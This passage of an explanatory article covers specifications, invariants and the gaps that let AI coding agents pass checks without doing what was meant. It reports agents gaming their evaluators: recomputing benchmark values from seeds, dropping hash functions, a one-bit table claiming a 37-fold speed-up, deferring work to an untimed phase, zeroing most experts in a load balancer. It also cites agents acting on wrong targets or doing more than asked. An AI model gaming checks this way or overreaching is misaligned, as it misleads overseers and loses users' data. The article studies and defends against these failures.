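# Specifying intended behaviour and invariants before an AI agent writes the code

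## What a specification, an invariant and a coding agent are

A software specification is a recorded statement of what a program must do and must never do. It may consist of prose, checks that a computer can run, or formulas in logic. The intent behind a program is what the people responsible for it want it to do, whether or not they have written it down. Specifications have always left out much of this intent. For most of the history of programming, this mattered less than one might expect, because the programmer usually knew the business and could ask about the rest.

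A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code in a loop, using the results of its checks as feedback. The agent decides whatever the specification leaves open and may choose something nobody wanted, which is why people are interested in stating the important requirements before it starts. The terms for this are much older than coding agents, and one small function is enough to introduce most of them.

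### A function that withdraws money

The function `withdraw(account, amount)` takes money out of a bank account. Its body can be a single line, `balance := balance − amount`. Three statements describe what the function is for.

- The precondition is what must be true before the function runs: the amount is greater than zero and no greater than the balance.
- The postcondition is what the function must make true by the time it ends: the balance equals the old balance minus the amount.
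- The invariant is a statement about the state of the system that must hold at every defined checkpoint, here after each call: no balance is below zero.

The web tutorial *How Design by Contract Works* works through nearly the same function with sample numbers. An account holds 100. A withdrawal of 30 meets the precondition and leaves 70, as the postcondition requires. A second withdrawal, of 100, fails the precondition because only 70 remains. An attempt to withdraw −50 also fails it because the amount is not positive.

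Suppose the specification had omitted the words "greater than zero". A withdrawal of −50 would then be allowed, because −50 is no greater than the balance of 70. The new balance would be 70 − (−50) = 120, which is what the postcondition requires and is not below zero. Every remaining condition would hold, but the customer would have gained 50 by asking to withdraw a negative sum.

Preconditions and postconditions also determine which code needs fixing. Meyer, in *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992), compared them to the terms of a contract between the calling code and the function it calls. If a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the caller; if the call meets the precondition and the postcondition still fails, the bug is in the function. Once a call has broken the precondition, the contract places no demand on the function, so the specification above doesn't define what `withdraw`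 does when a customer with 70 asks for 100. It could report an error, do nothing, or pay out the 70. If the bank wants a particular one of these behaviours, it has to be added to the specification.

Invariants, by contrast, belong to no single function. In *Invariants*, the programmer Dave Thomas (pragdave) describes an invariant as a property of the state rather than of the code. His example is an accounting system in which debits must balance credits. The books may be out of balance between recording the debit and recording the credit, provided that nobody outside can see the system at that moment. Meyer likewise requires an invariant to hold once an object exists and after every public operation on it, but allows it to fail in between. Some authors use the word more strictly, for a statement that is true in every state of every execution, so it helps to check when a given invariant must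 hold.

An invariant always holds if it is true at the start and every operation that begins with it true leaves it true. For the bank account, the first condition is met because the bank opens no account with a negative balance. Withdrawals meet the second because if the amount is at most the balance, then balance − amount is at least zero. By induction, no sequence of withdrawals can break the invariant, so there is no need to check every possible history of an account. Other operations on the account, such as charging a fee, must also preserve the invariant, and the proof fails if any one of them does not.

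### The Hoare triple

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact way to write the connection between a precondition, a program and a postcondition. His own notation was P{Q}R. Most later authors move the braces and write {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program (the "command") and Q the postcondition. For the withdrawal:

{balance = b and 0 < amount ≤ b} `withdraw(account, amount)` {balance = b − amount}

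In words, if before `withdraw` runs the balance is b and the amount is more than zero and at most b, then the balance is b minus the amount when `withdraw` finishes. The letter b is just a name for the old balance.

Hoare also supplied rules for calculating with the triple. Under his rule for assignment, if a statement is to be true of x after the line `x := f`, it must be true of f before it. In the one-line body of `withdraw`, for "balance ≥ 0" to hold afterwards, "balance − amount ≥ 0" must hold beforehand, so the amount must be at most the balance. A machine could therefore have derived the ban on overdrafts from the invariant by substitution. The other half of the precondition, that the amount be positive, follows from neither the invariant nor the postcondition, so it has to come from a person who knows what a withdrawal is.

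Hoare wrote that the triple describes the results "provided that the program successfully terminates". A version of `withdraw` that loops forever therefore satisfies the triple, since it never finishes with a wrong balance. Computer scientists call this guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) extended this division to programs that run several processes at once and may be meant to run forever. A safety property means that something bad never happens, for example "no balance ever falls below zero". A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for example "every valid withdrawal request eventually completes".

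*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of liveness to go with a formal definition of safety. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, the last state repeats forever.

- A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has some finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

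A log that shows balances of 100, 70 and −30 violates the safety property at its third entry, and no later entry can undo that. A log in which a request has waited through a million entries has not yet violated the liveness property, because the request might complete at the next entry. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of executions is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, total correctness combines partial correctness, a safety property, with termination, a liveness property.

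People who write specifications tend to begin with prohibitions, and prohibitions alone are far too easy to satisfy. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, a tutorial for his specification language TLA+, gives the standard example. Mutual exclusion is the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section (a stretch of code reserved for one process at a time) together. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section obeys the rule perfectly. The bank's equivalent is a `withdraw` that does nothing. Here are four candidate bodies for the function, for calls that meet the precondition:

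| Body of `withdraw` | No balance below zero | Hoare triple | Every call ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the amount | holds | holds | holds |
| Returns at once, changing nothing | holds | fails | holds |
| Sets the balance to zero | holds | fails, unless the amount is the whole balance | holds |
| Loops forever | holds | holds | fails |

The invariant holds in every row. Ruling out the second and third bodies requires the postcondition, and ruling out the last requires a liveness property.

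A guarantee that a call will "eventually" finish may be of little use to a customer standing at a cash machine. Lamport points out that adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If a call must end within two seconds, watching it for two seconds is enough to catch a violation. For ordinary software the deadline is often the better thing to write down, because a test can watch only a finite run and so can never refute a bare "eventually". Lamport still defends the unbounded version as a useful compromise, because an algorithm that never finishes will not finish in two seconds, and checking whether it finishes at all is usually easier than modelling time.

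### The loop in which a coding agent works

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe the work of a coding agent with four letters. P is now the program, not the precondition of a Hoare triple. R is the set of requirements, in other words the specification. M is the model of the environment: the conditions that the people or tools checking the program assume, such as the kinds of input, the workload and the possible failures. (It has nothing to do with a language model.) E is the evaluator, whatever decides that a program is accepted: a test suite, a reviewer, a proof checker or some mixture. The agent revises P until

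E(P, R, M) = pass.

In a typical run of the loop, the agent writes a first version of P and submits it to E. If E rejects the program, it returns feedback, such as an error message or a timing, which the agent uses to write the next version. R, M and E stay fixed throughout. For `withdraw`, R could be the triple, the invariant and a two-second deadline. M could be the assumption that amounts are whole numbers of cents and that requests arrive one at a time. E could be forty tests. Often nobody writes M down, and it is only implicit in the tests, which happen to send one request at a time.

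Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives an example of the loop. With each new model release, the company gives its AI system Claude some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. An optimiser this strong is also likely to find any gaps in the correctness checks that would let it make the code faster.

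What a "pass" shows depends on the kind of evaluator. A test runs the program on chosen inputs, so a pass shows that the program behaved correctly on those inputs. "Start with 100, withdraw 30, expect 70" is a reasonable test, but a function body that always sets the balance to 70 passes it. Hoare complained in 1969 that a programmer tries a program on a fair variety of cases and then believes that it will always work.

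A model checker explores the states that a description of an algorithm can reach, typically at a small fixed size. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that lead to it. In Lamport's tutorial, the reader runs a model checker called TLC on a simple locking algorithm. TLC confirms that two processes never hold the lock together. It then finds a behaviour in which one process waits forever while another repeatedly takes and releases the lock. This is a liveness failure, which no finite test run could have established. These results apply to the description at the size checked, and the code that finally runs may differ from that description.

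A proof covers more because, if the proof system is sound, it establishes that P satisfies R on every execution that M admits, as Krentsel and colleagues write. It doesn't cover executions outside M. Suppose two customers share an account holding 100, and each asks for 80 at the same moment. Both requests can pass the balance check before either amount is subtracted, leaving the account at −60. A proof that assumed one request at a time is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this case. Meyer gave the same warning about preconditions in parallel programs, using the example of a queue that another client fills between the check and the call. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between M and the real world the model gap, and the difference between R and the intent the requirement gap.

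### From flowcharts to agents

The idea of attaching logical statements to programs goes back to Robert Floyd, who annotated flowcharts with them in 1967. Hoare attached them to program text instead, which let a proof follow the program's structure piece by piece. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that this convenience made Hoare's version the standard one. Hoare expected that the rising cost of programming errors would eventually make proofs worth the trouble, but he admitted that they would not spread until the techniques became much more powerful.

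Meyer's design by contract takes less work because it doesn't require proofs. In his programming language, Eiffel, programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants in the program itself, and the computer can check them as the program runs. However, these checks catch a violation only when it occurs. Thomas, who credits Meyer's book with changing the way he codes, says Eiffel never became popular. Lamport has heard that many software engineers are uncomfortable with mathematics, and that quite a few are afraid of it. Most programmers relied on tests and kept their invariants in their heads.

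That arrangement depended on a person who both knew the intent and wrote the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. Both companies are AI developers describing their own work, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

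Krentsel and colleagues observe that agents often lack the knowledge of a particular field or organisation that experienced developers use to fill gaps in R and M. Reading the code afterwards can catch the resulting mistakes, but this gets harder as the volume of code grows. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. A bank employee writing `withdraw` by hand would probably have rejected negative amounts without being asked, but an agent might not, so it is safer to write the condition down.

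## How a program can pass its checks and still not do what was meant

The missing "greater than zero" in the withdrawal example is a fault in the requirements, so testing against them will never reveal it. The shared account that ended at −60 had sound requirements, but the proof assumed that requests arrive one at a time. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of coding-agent failure from a third, which better checking can fix.

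### Three gaps between a pass and a working program

The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements R and the intent I, and the model gap is the difference between the model M and the real world W. The intent has no official written version, because any part of it that somebody writes down becomes part of R. The agent's loop doesn't address either gap, because the agent revises only the program.

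The evaluation gap lies inside the loop and exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under conditions that M already includes. For example, the function body that always sets the balance to 70 breaks the postcondition but passes the one test. More tests narrow this gap, and a sound proof closes it for the given R and M.

Even tests that specialists wrote to grade agents can miss many failures. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, one AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the code might break and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it, and a second agent discarded tests for anything the description had not asked for. By this measure, 1,545 of the solutions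 (34.4%) broke a requirement of their task. In one task, the official tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another, and the agent's code passed by cutting the end off the file, which made it useless. These verdicts depend partly on an AI reviewer's reading of each task, though each comes with a test that anyone can rerun. Where a description only hinted at a behaviour, such as accepting file names that contain a colon, Yao and colleagues blamed the description rather than the code.

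Cutting off the end of the file is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means satisfying the specification or the evaluator in a way that defeats the intent. Krentsel and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases in which a requirement gap or a model gap lets unwanted behaviour improve the score. If a program contains a timing bug that the tests happen to miss, that is an ordinary false acceptance. It becomes reward hacking in their sense if the agent removed the locks that prevented the bug because the program then ran faster, and the test workload never triggers the bug. Neither usage implies that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

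A requirement gap can arise in four ways:

- Omission: "put and get values" leaves out that a database must still hold the values after a crash.
- Ambiguity: "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team.
- Conflict: a strict limit on response time may clash with a rule to encrypt every request, and nobody has written down which comes first.
- Change: the rule "no balance below zero" was right until the bank began to offer overdrafts, and somebody then has to revise it while the program is in use.

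Model gaps come from assumptions about how the program will run or how the evaluator observes it. A test may replace an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limit on requests per minute. A proof that data survives a crash may assume that the disk writes data out when told to, but some disks do not. Such assumptions can also be true at first and become false when someone updates a driver or replaces a machine.

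### What agents did with an incomplete database specification

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed record of these gaps in whole databases that AI agents wrote from scratch. Each was a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The team chose this kind of program partly because its correctness is easy to state: a read must return exactly the bytes last written under that key. Their system, Jitskit, takes a specification as three cards.

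| Card | What it covers | Entries in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the store must do | Read, write, modify and delete; a read returns the last value written; several threads may use the store at once |
| Environment | The machine and its limits | 64 virtual processors, solid-state disks, a memory budget of 8 GB |
| Workload | The expected traffic | 250 million keys, values of 100 bytes, half reads and half writes, a few keys far more popular than the rest, a 30-second run |

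The agents then work in rounds. A planner proposes a design and a coder implements it. Tests check the code for correctness and a benchmark measures its speed. A critic, also an AI agent, reads the code and the measurements and advises the planner on the next round. In the main experiments, the agents worked for 50 rounds on each specification, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the underlying model.

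The first workable store from a card with "8 GB memory budget" used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. The agent had given the entire budget to the index, the table that records where each value is, leaving nothing for incoming requests, housekeeping or the operating system's cache. The human author had not written down a need for spare memory, assuming that any reasonable design would leave some. The store did fail its checks, although it stayed within the stated budget until traffic arrived. The team added a field for operational headroom to the card, and the same agent then left about 15% of the budget free.

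In the second case, the program did pass its checks. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported that a store had become roughly six times faster. A human reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code and discovered a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The standard YCSB benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed, a starting number for the generator, instead of using real data. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. With the figures on the example card, the values would take 25 GB and the seeds only 4 GB, so a store like this fits in memory and rarely needs the disk.

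The checks passed because the recomputed bytes matched the bytes the benchmark had written. A real customer's data cannot be recomputed from a seed, so the store would have lost it. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values on each run so that the program cannot derive them. They also recommend tests that force the store to keep real data by restarting it or limiting its memory.

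Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps in this case. The requirements did not state that the store must preserve whatever a client supplies, and the benchmark used predictable values, although real values are not predictable. They argue that fixing one fault would not fix the other. The first fault is open to doubt, because the requirement card did include the rule that a read returns the last value written. Once M admits arbitrary values, that rule already excludes a store that can only regenerate predictable ones. On that reading, the requirement was adequate and only the benchmark was at fault. Either way, it is still good advice to write down that the store must keep client data, since a reviewer would then have known what to look for.

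In the third case, the same code could be a trick or a legitimate optimisation, depending on the specification. Throughput jumped again on a recording of real traffic from Meta. A key-value store normally uses a hash function to scatter keys over the slots of a table, and handles the collisions when two keys land in the same slot. The agent had removed the hash function and used the lowest binary digits of each key as its slot number. The keys in the test data were whole numbers from a dense range, and the agent had sized the table to fit them, so every key had its own slot. In a table with eight slots, keys 0 to 7 fit perfectly, but key 11 lands on slot 3, which key 3 already occupies. The agent's code could not handle this kind of collision and would have returned wrong data without any error.

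Nobody had written down what kinds of key the store should accept, and the checks passed because they used only dense whole-number keys. The fix was to shuffle the keys randomly before each run, using a seed that the agent could not see. This forced the agent to restore a real hash function, which reduced throughput by 17%. Some deployments do have dense whole-number keys, however. Liu and colleagues recommend that the owners of these deployments state this on the workload card, which makes the shortcut the kind of specialisation that Jitskit is supposed to find.

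### The auditor and what it missed

These early runs led the team to add another AI agent, the auditor. It periodically reads the whole program, compares it with the three cards and looks for behaviour that passes the tests but breaks an assumption nobody wrote down. It then writes new tests, which every later version must pass. In the run on Meta's traffic, the auditor ran once every 15 rounds and wrote the shuffled-key test that rejected the version with the missing hash function.

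Code auditing has a mixed record. In the same run, an agent allowed a new value to overwrite an old one of equal length in place. A thread reading during the overwrite could receive half of each value, and the version marker that should have revealed the problem did not change. Ten passes of code auditing missed the fault. A test that embedded each key in its value caught it, in 3 reads out of 675 million. In another case, the agent replaced the database with a 25 MB table that held one bit per key and stored no values, then reported a 37-fold speed-up. Auditing missed this too, and the team responded by checking every value in full. Auditing a program for suspicious ideas and running it on a very large number of inputs evidently find different faults, so neither can replace the other.

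Liu and colleagues tested the finished pipeline on 18 specifications that varied the memory budget from 3 to 32 GB, the mix of reads and writes, key popularity, value size and traffic source. They compared the results with those of four established systems, FASTER, F2, RocksDB and Redis. Jitskit's stores passed every test, including those the auditor had added, and were faster than the best established system on all 18 specifications. The margin ranged from 7% on Twitter traffic to 4.6 times on a workload of almost all writes. The team also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model, cards and number of rounds, but no planner, critic or auditor. On some specifications it gamed the benchmark. In one run, it postponed index updates until an untimed validation phase. On the other specifications it was slower than Jitskit, by up to 5.4 times.

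The full run on Meta's traffic took under 12 hours and cost $79, and the median cost per specification was $63. About 90% of the $79 went on the planner and coder, 9% on the critic and 1% on the auditor. These sums exclude human labour. According to Liu and colleagues, the largest cost was closing the gap between what the humans meant and what the agent could measure.

The team itself gives an important reason for caution about the speed comparison. Part of Jitskit's advantage may come from leaving out work that a database in long-term use has to do. None of the 18 stores reclaims the space taken up by old data, because the space never fills up in a 30-second run, whereas FASTER reclaims it continuously. Several of the new stores would shut down when they reached a fixed limit, at least one could lose writes, and others cut or pad any value whose length differs from the one on the card. The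 missing clean-up results from an evaluator that does not accurately reflect deployment, while the fixed value length results from a fault in the cards.

### A load balancer with nothing wrong in its model of the world

In the database cases, a requirement gap is hard to distinguish from a model gap. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case in *Let the Barbarians In*. Some large AI models consist of many sub-networks called experts, each of which handles part of the input. Popular experts receive far more work than others, so a program called a load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to run and which processor to put each copy on. The team had an AI system improve such a program. Half of the program's score came from speed and half from how evenly it spread the work, measured as the average load per processor divided by the highest load.

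The ratio of average load to highest load doesn't depend on how much work gets done. If four processors have loads of 90, 50, 40 and 20, the average is 50 and the highest is 90, so the ratio is 0.56. If the balancer rejects work until every processor has a load of 20, the ratio rises to a perfect 1. The AI system did something similar, achieving excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy running.

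Krentsel and colleagues point out that the result can be explained without a model gap. Even if the test traffic had matched real traffic perfectly, the score would still have rewarded the balancer for refusing to serve most of the experts. A more realistic simulator, the usual remedy when a program fails in deployment, would therefore not have helped. The three papers come from overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley, so they are not independent support for the framework, but each of these faults is concrete enough to examine on its own.

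### Can anyone show that the gaps are closed?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that for programs in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that a specification is complete, however good the specification becomes as each incident adds a rule.

For the requirement gap, a certificate would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Asking them about every possible execution would fail because much of what people want is tacit, and they can judge a case more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. They also change their minds when they see the program work. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Listing every execution would also first require listing every condition in the world that might matter, which amounts to closing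 the model gap.

The other route replaces the people with a predictor of their judgements. If the predictor learns from past judgements, many predictors will agree on all the recorded cases but disagree on new ones, and the record does not show which is right. If somebody writes the predictor by hand, it must capture how people handle unfamiliar situations and revise their views, which would require something close to a simulation of a person.

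Reasoning within the model M cannot rule out a model gap, because the claim that M leaves out nothing important is about things outside M. Testing in the real world does not rely on M, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and others have not arisen yet. A complete formal description of the world would be a larger model, and we would still have to ask whether it left out anything important.

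The exception is a task with firm limits. Suppose a buyer only wants an 8-bit adder to return (x + y) mod 256, the remainder after dividing the sum by 256, for any inputs x and y from 0 to 255. For 200 and 100 it should return 44. The formula states the whole intent, and M can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic, so both gaps are closed for this property. If the buyer also cares about speed, power consumption or behaviour in the heat, each needs its own requirements and assumptions, and the gaps can reopen.

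The argument is convincing, but its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Even if nobody can certify that the gap is closed, it may be small or already closed, and the argument provides no way to estimate its size. It also sets a demanding standard by requiring R to permit all acceptable behaviour and nothing else. A bank would often settle for a specification that forbids some harmless behaviour, as long as everything it permits is acceptable. This is easier to achieve because the bank can prohibit whatever it is unsure about. Someone must still judge whether the remaining behaviour is acceptable, so the difficulty with tacit knowledge persists, though it is smaller.

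Many real tasks lie between the adder and the open world. When an agent's job is to speed up an existing program, the old version provides an output to compare against for any input, so the agent has less to guess. But the old version may contain mistakes, and nobody can try every input. In formal mathematics the model gap practically disappears, but the requirement gap can remain when a statement is translated from ordinary language. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes how researchers compared an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow with its version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it proved a weaker result than the written text. The machine had checked the Lean version correctly, but a person still had to notice that the two statements differed.

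### Whether more capable agents will fill the gaps themselves

A human engineer would have left some memory free without being told. As models improve, they might do the same, and detailed specifications would then matter less. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, takes this view in its announcement *Introducing FrontierCode*. The announcement argues that existing benchmarks give models too much guidance and that the best current models "need far less hand-holding". Cognition's benchmark, released in June 2026, therefore leaves the agent to work out what a codebase's maintainers would want.

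The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October with harder tasks and more criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers things an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring place, the agent should fix both. Cognition reports that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle with unstated constraints. Eight models that had scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version scored between 18% and 45.5% on the new one, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. This fits the idea that stronger models infer more, but the new tasks also require larger code changes, so inference may explain only part of the spread.

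Working out what somebody wants and building it are separate skills. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), six models built software projects from vague requirements and could question a simulated user. The best overall score was 38.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall.

Some constraints cannot be inferred. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) took 49 small programming problems, removed some of the requirements from each description and turned those requirements into hidden tests. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions that passed the visible test, an average of 54.5% per problem failed a hidden test, compared with 63.5% for the older GPT-4.1. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance. On more than 90% of the problems, the solutions that passed the visible test either all passed the hidden tests or all failed,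 so generating more solutions would not have helped much.

The averages overstate how much better guessing could improve the results, because they combine hidden rules that models follow by default with rules that no reader could guess. In one problem, the description was to return the prime factors of a number, and the hidden rule was to list them in ascending order. Both models always complied, because the usual method produces the factors in that order. In another, the description was to return a sorted copy of a list, and the hidden rule was to sort in descending order if the sum of the first and last elements is even. A far more capable model would fail just as reliably on this problem unless it asked.

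Krentsel and colleagues likewise expect that, in practice, stronger agents will resolve the common, well-documented omissions, leaving rare conditions and facts peculiar to one organisation. Their example is a storage system whose agent has learned how deletion normally works. More examples of ordinary deletion won't settle whether a deleted file should stay deleted after the company restores a backup, because somebody with authority over the system has to decide. They add that each further gap may take more effort to find than the last. This is a forecast, and they call for research to measure it.

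Capability does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts either. Claude Opus 4.7 must have learned what a database is for from many examples in training. Yet when Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code with that model on photo traffic from the Chinese company Tencent, it stored only a short prefix for each key and recomputed the values, much like the earlier store with its seeds. A stronger optimiser given the same score may find such shortcuts sooner. If so, better inference about what was meant would make shortcuts less likely, while better search would make them more likely, and none of these studies measures which effect is larger.

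An agent that cannot infer what was meant can ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do. It used 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of code, and varied how precisely the instruction named the action, its target and the system it would affect. The agents could act without anyone's approval. Of the runs where they acted, 55.8% to 67.8% touched the wrong thing or did more than the task required, depending on the combination of agent and model. The combination with the most safe successes, the OpenCode agent running DeepSeek-v4, also had the most actions on wrong targets and the most that went too far. It asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs, compared with 38.3% when the same agent ran the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used small or older models in simulated systems, so the rates may not apply to the best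 agents of late 2026.

How an instruction identified its target affected safety far more than anything else Ji and colleagues varied. When the instruction referred to "the old one" and several objects fitted that description, only 8.6% of the actions were safe, compared with 67.9% when it named the exact object.

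## Conservation of money as a worked invariant

Naming the exact object makes a single instruction safer, but a banking program has to handle millions of requests that nobody has seen yet, so its specification needs rules that hold for all of them. The usual first rule is conservation, which means that moving money between accounts neither creates nor destroys any. This rule is easy to state, and a computer can check it by adding up the balances, but it rules out far fewer wrong programs than one might expect.

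### Three accounts and a constant total

A bank has three accounts, A, B and C, which hold 100, 50 and 0, for a total of 150. The function `transfer(from, to, amount)` subtracts `amount` from the `from` account and adds it to the `to` account. After a transfer of 30 from A to B, the balances are 70, 80 and 0, which still add up to 150.

The same holds for any amount m and any two different accounts. If S is the total before the transfer and S′ the total after it, then

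S′ = S − m + m = S,

because every other balance contributes the same to both totals.

This covers one transfer. The bank opens with 150 and every transfer preserves the total, so the total is 150 in every state the bank can reach, by the same induction as for the rule against negative balances. A property that holds in the opening state and that every transfer preserves is an inductive invariant.

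The proof works for a bank with ten million accounts as well as for one with three. It would no longer hold if somebody added a function that pays interest.

### Between the debit and the credit

As in Thomas's accounting example, the books don't balance halfway through the transfer. After the program takes 30 from A and before it adds 30 to B, the total is 120.

Learn TLA+'s *An Example* shows a model checker finding this. Alice and Bob start with 10 each, and a transfer subtracts from Alice in one step and adds to Bob in the next. When the invariant requires the total to stay constant, the checker reports a violation between the two steps. The tutorial then merges them into one step, which represents a database transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that are made either completely or not at all. (Without one, a crash halfway through a transfer would make the loss permanent.) The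 invariant should therefore read "the balances add up to 150 whenever no transaction is partway through".

Computing the total requires just as much care. Suppose an auditing program reads 100 from A, then the transfer happens, and then the program reads 80 from B and 0 from C. It reports a total of 180 although nothing is wrong. The program needs to read all the balances as they stood at one moment.

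Some transfers, such as a payment that takes a day to reach another branch, cannot fit into one transaction, so the formula needs a separate term for the money in transit. If T is that amount, a correct program obeys the rule "when T is zero, the balances add up to 150", but the induction fails. In a state where the balances add up to 100 and T is 30, the rule holds because it applies only when T is zero. When the 30 arrives, T becomes zero and the balances add up to 130, which breaks the rule.

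No correct program gets into that state, since taking 30 from 150 leaves 120. The rule by itself doesn't exclude it, however. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, calls such a state a counterexample to induction. If the property is true of the program, every such counterexample must be unreachable. The cure is a stronger invariant that excludes the bad states:

sum of balances + T = 150.

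Sending money moves it from a balance into T, and receiving it moves it from T into a balance, so both operations preserve this sum. When T is zero, this gives the original rule. The stronger version is also more convenient because it holds while money is in transit.

### Wrong programs that keep the total

A customer now asks the bank to pay B from A. The table gives the balances that different programs leave behind.

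| Program | Request | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pay 30 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 150 |
| Does nothing | pay 30 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Pays the wrong account | pay 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Overdraws | pay 130 | −30 | 180 | 0 | 150 |
| Repeats a retried payment | pay 30 | 40 | 110 | 0 | 150 |

A postcondition removes the program that does nothing: after a successful transfer, the payer's balance is lower by the amount.

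The program that pays C meets this postcondition, because A did lose 30, but it breaks a frame condition, which is a statement of what an operation must leave unchanged. Here, every account other than the payer's and the payee's must keep its old balance. C must then stay at 0, and since the total is 150, B must hold 80. Together, the three clauses determine the payee's balance, although none of them specifies it directly.

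Most people would state the payee's gain anyway, which makes the specification easier to read. The postcondition and the frame condition then imply conservation, because A loses 30, B gains 30 and nothing else changes. This makes the invariant redundant for `transfer`, but it is worth keeping because it also applies to functions whose postconditions nobody has written yet, and an auditor can check it without knowing which transfers took place.

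Frame conditions are easy to forget because they seem too obvious to write down. The requirement "A loses 30 and B gains 30", read strictly, allows a program to move 10 from D to E in the same call. But "nothing else changes" can be too strict, because it forbids writing a log entry or sending a receipt. It is safer to list what the operation may change and forbid all other changes.

To rule out the overdraft, the specification needs a lower bound of zero on every customer's balance. It also needs to say what happens when a customer asks for too much. For example, the bank might refuse the payment, leave all balances unchanged and tell the customer. The specification should allow this refusal only when the funds are insufficient. Otherwise it would allow a program that refuses every payment, which is no more useful than the program that does nothing. Two simultaneous transfers can still break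 the lower bound, as with the shared account that ended at −60. Learn TLA+ finds the same fault even when the debit and the credit happen in a single step and the total stays correct throughout.

The last program in the table makes the same payment twice, and each transfer meets every clause so far. The customer's phone sent the request, the bank paid, the reply got lost, and the phone sent the request again. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, a test report on a database built for financial transactions, quotes the database's documentation, which explains that a client that gets no reply can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. The missing clause is a once-only rule: each payment request carries an identifier, and the bank makes at most one transfer for each identifier. TigerBeetle requires a unique identifier on every transfer. Comparing accounts and amounts would not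 be enough, because a customer may want to pay the same person 30 twice. The rule also requires the phone to reuse the original identifier when it retries.

The specification should also have a separate clause for payments from an account to itself. If A holds 100 and a request pays 30 from A to A, a program might read both balances as 100, write 70 for the payer, then write 130 for the payee. A now holds 130, and the total has risen from 150 to 180. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it applies only to two different accounts. The first requirement in the wire-transfer exercise that opens *Practical TLA+* (Wayne, 2018) is that each wire must be between two different people.

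### Deposits, fees and double entry

Real banks take in money and pay it out, so the sum of the customers' balances doesn't stay constant. The formula becomes

customers' total now = total at the start + deposits − withdrawals − fees.

Suppose C deposits 40, A withdraws 20, and A then pays 30 to B and a fee of 1. The customers' total should be 150 + 40 − 20 − 1 = 169. This formula is correct but awkward, because every new product adds a term that somebody has to remember.

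Double-entry bookkeeping, which the mathematician Luca Pacioli published in 1494, avoids the extra terms by adding accounts. The bank's cash gets an account and so does its fee income. Each account records debits and credits, and every transaction must contain equal amounts of both. If credits count as positive and debits as negative, the example looks like this:

| After | A | B | C | Fee income | Cash | Sum |
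|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| C deposits 40 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −190 | 0 |
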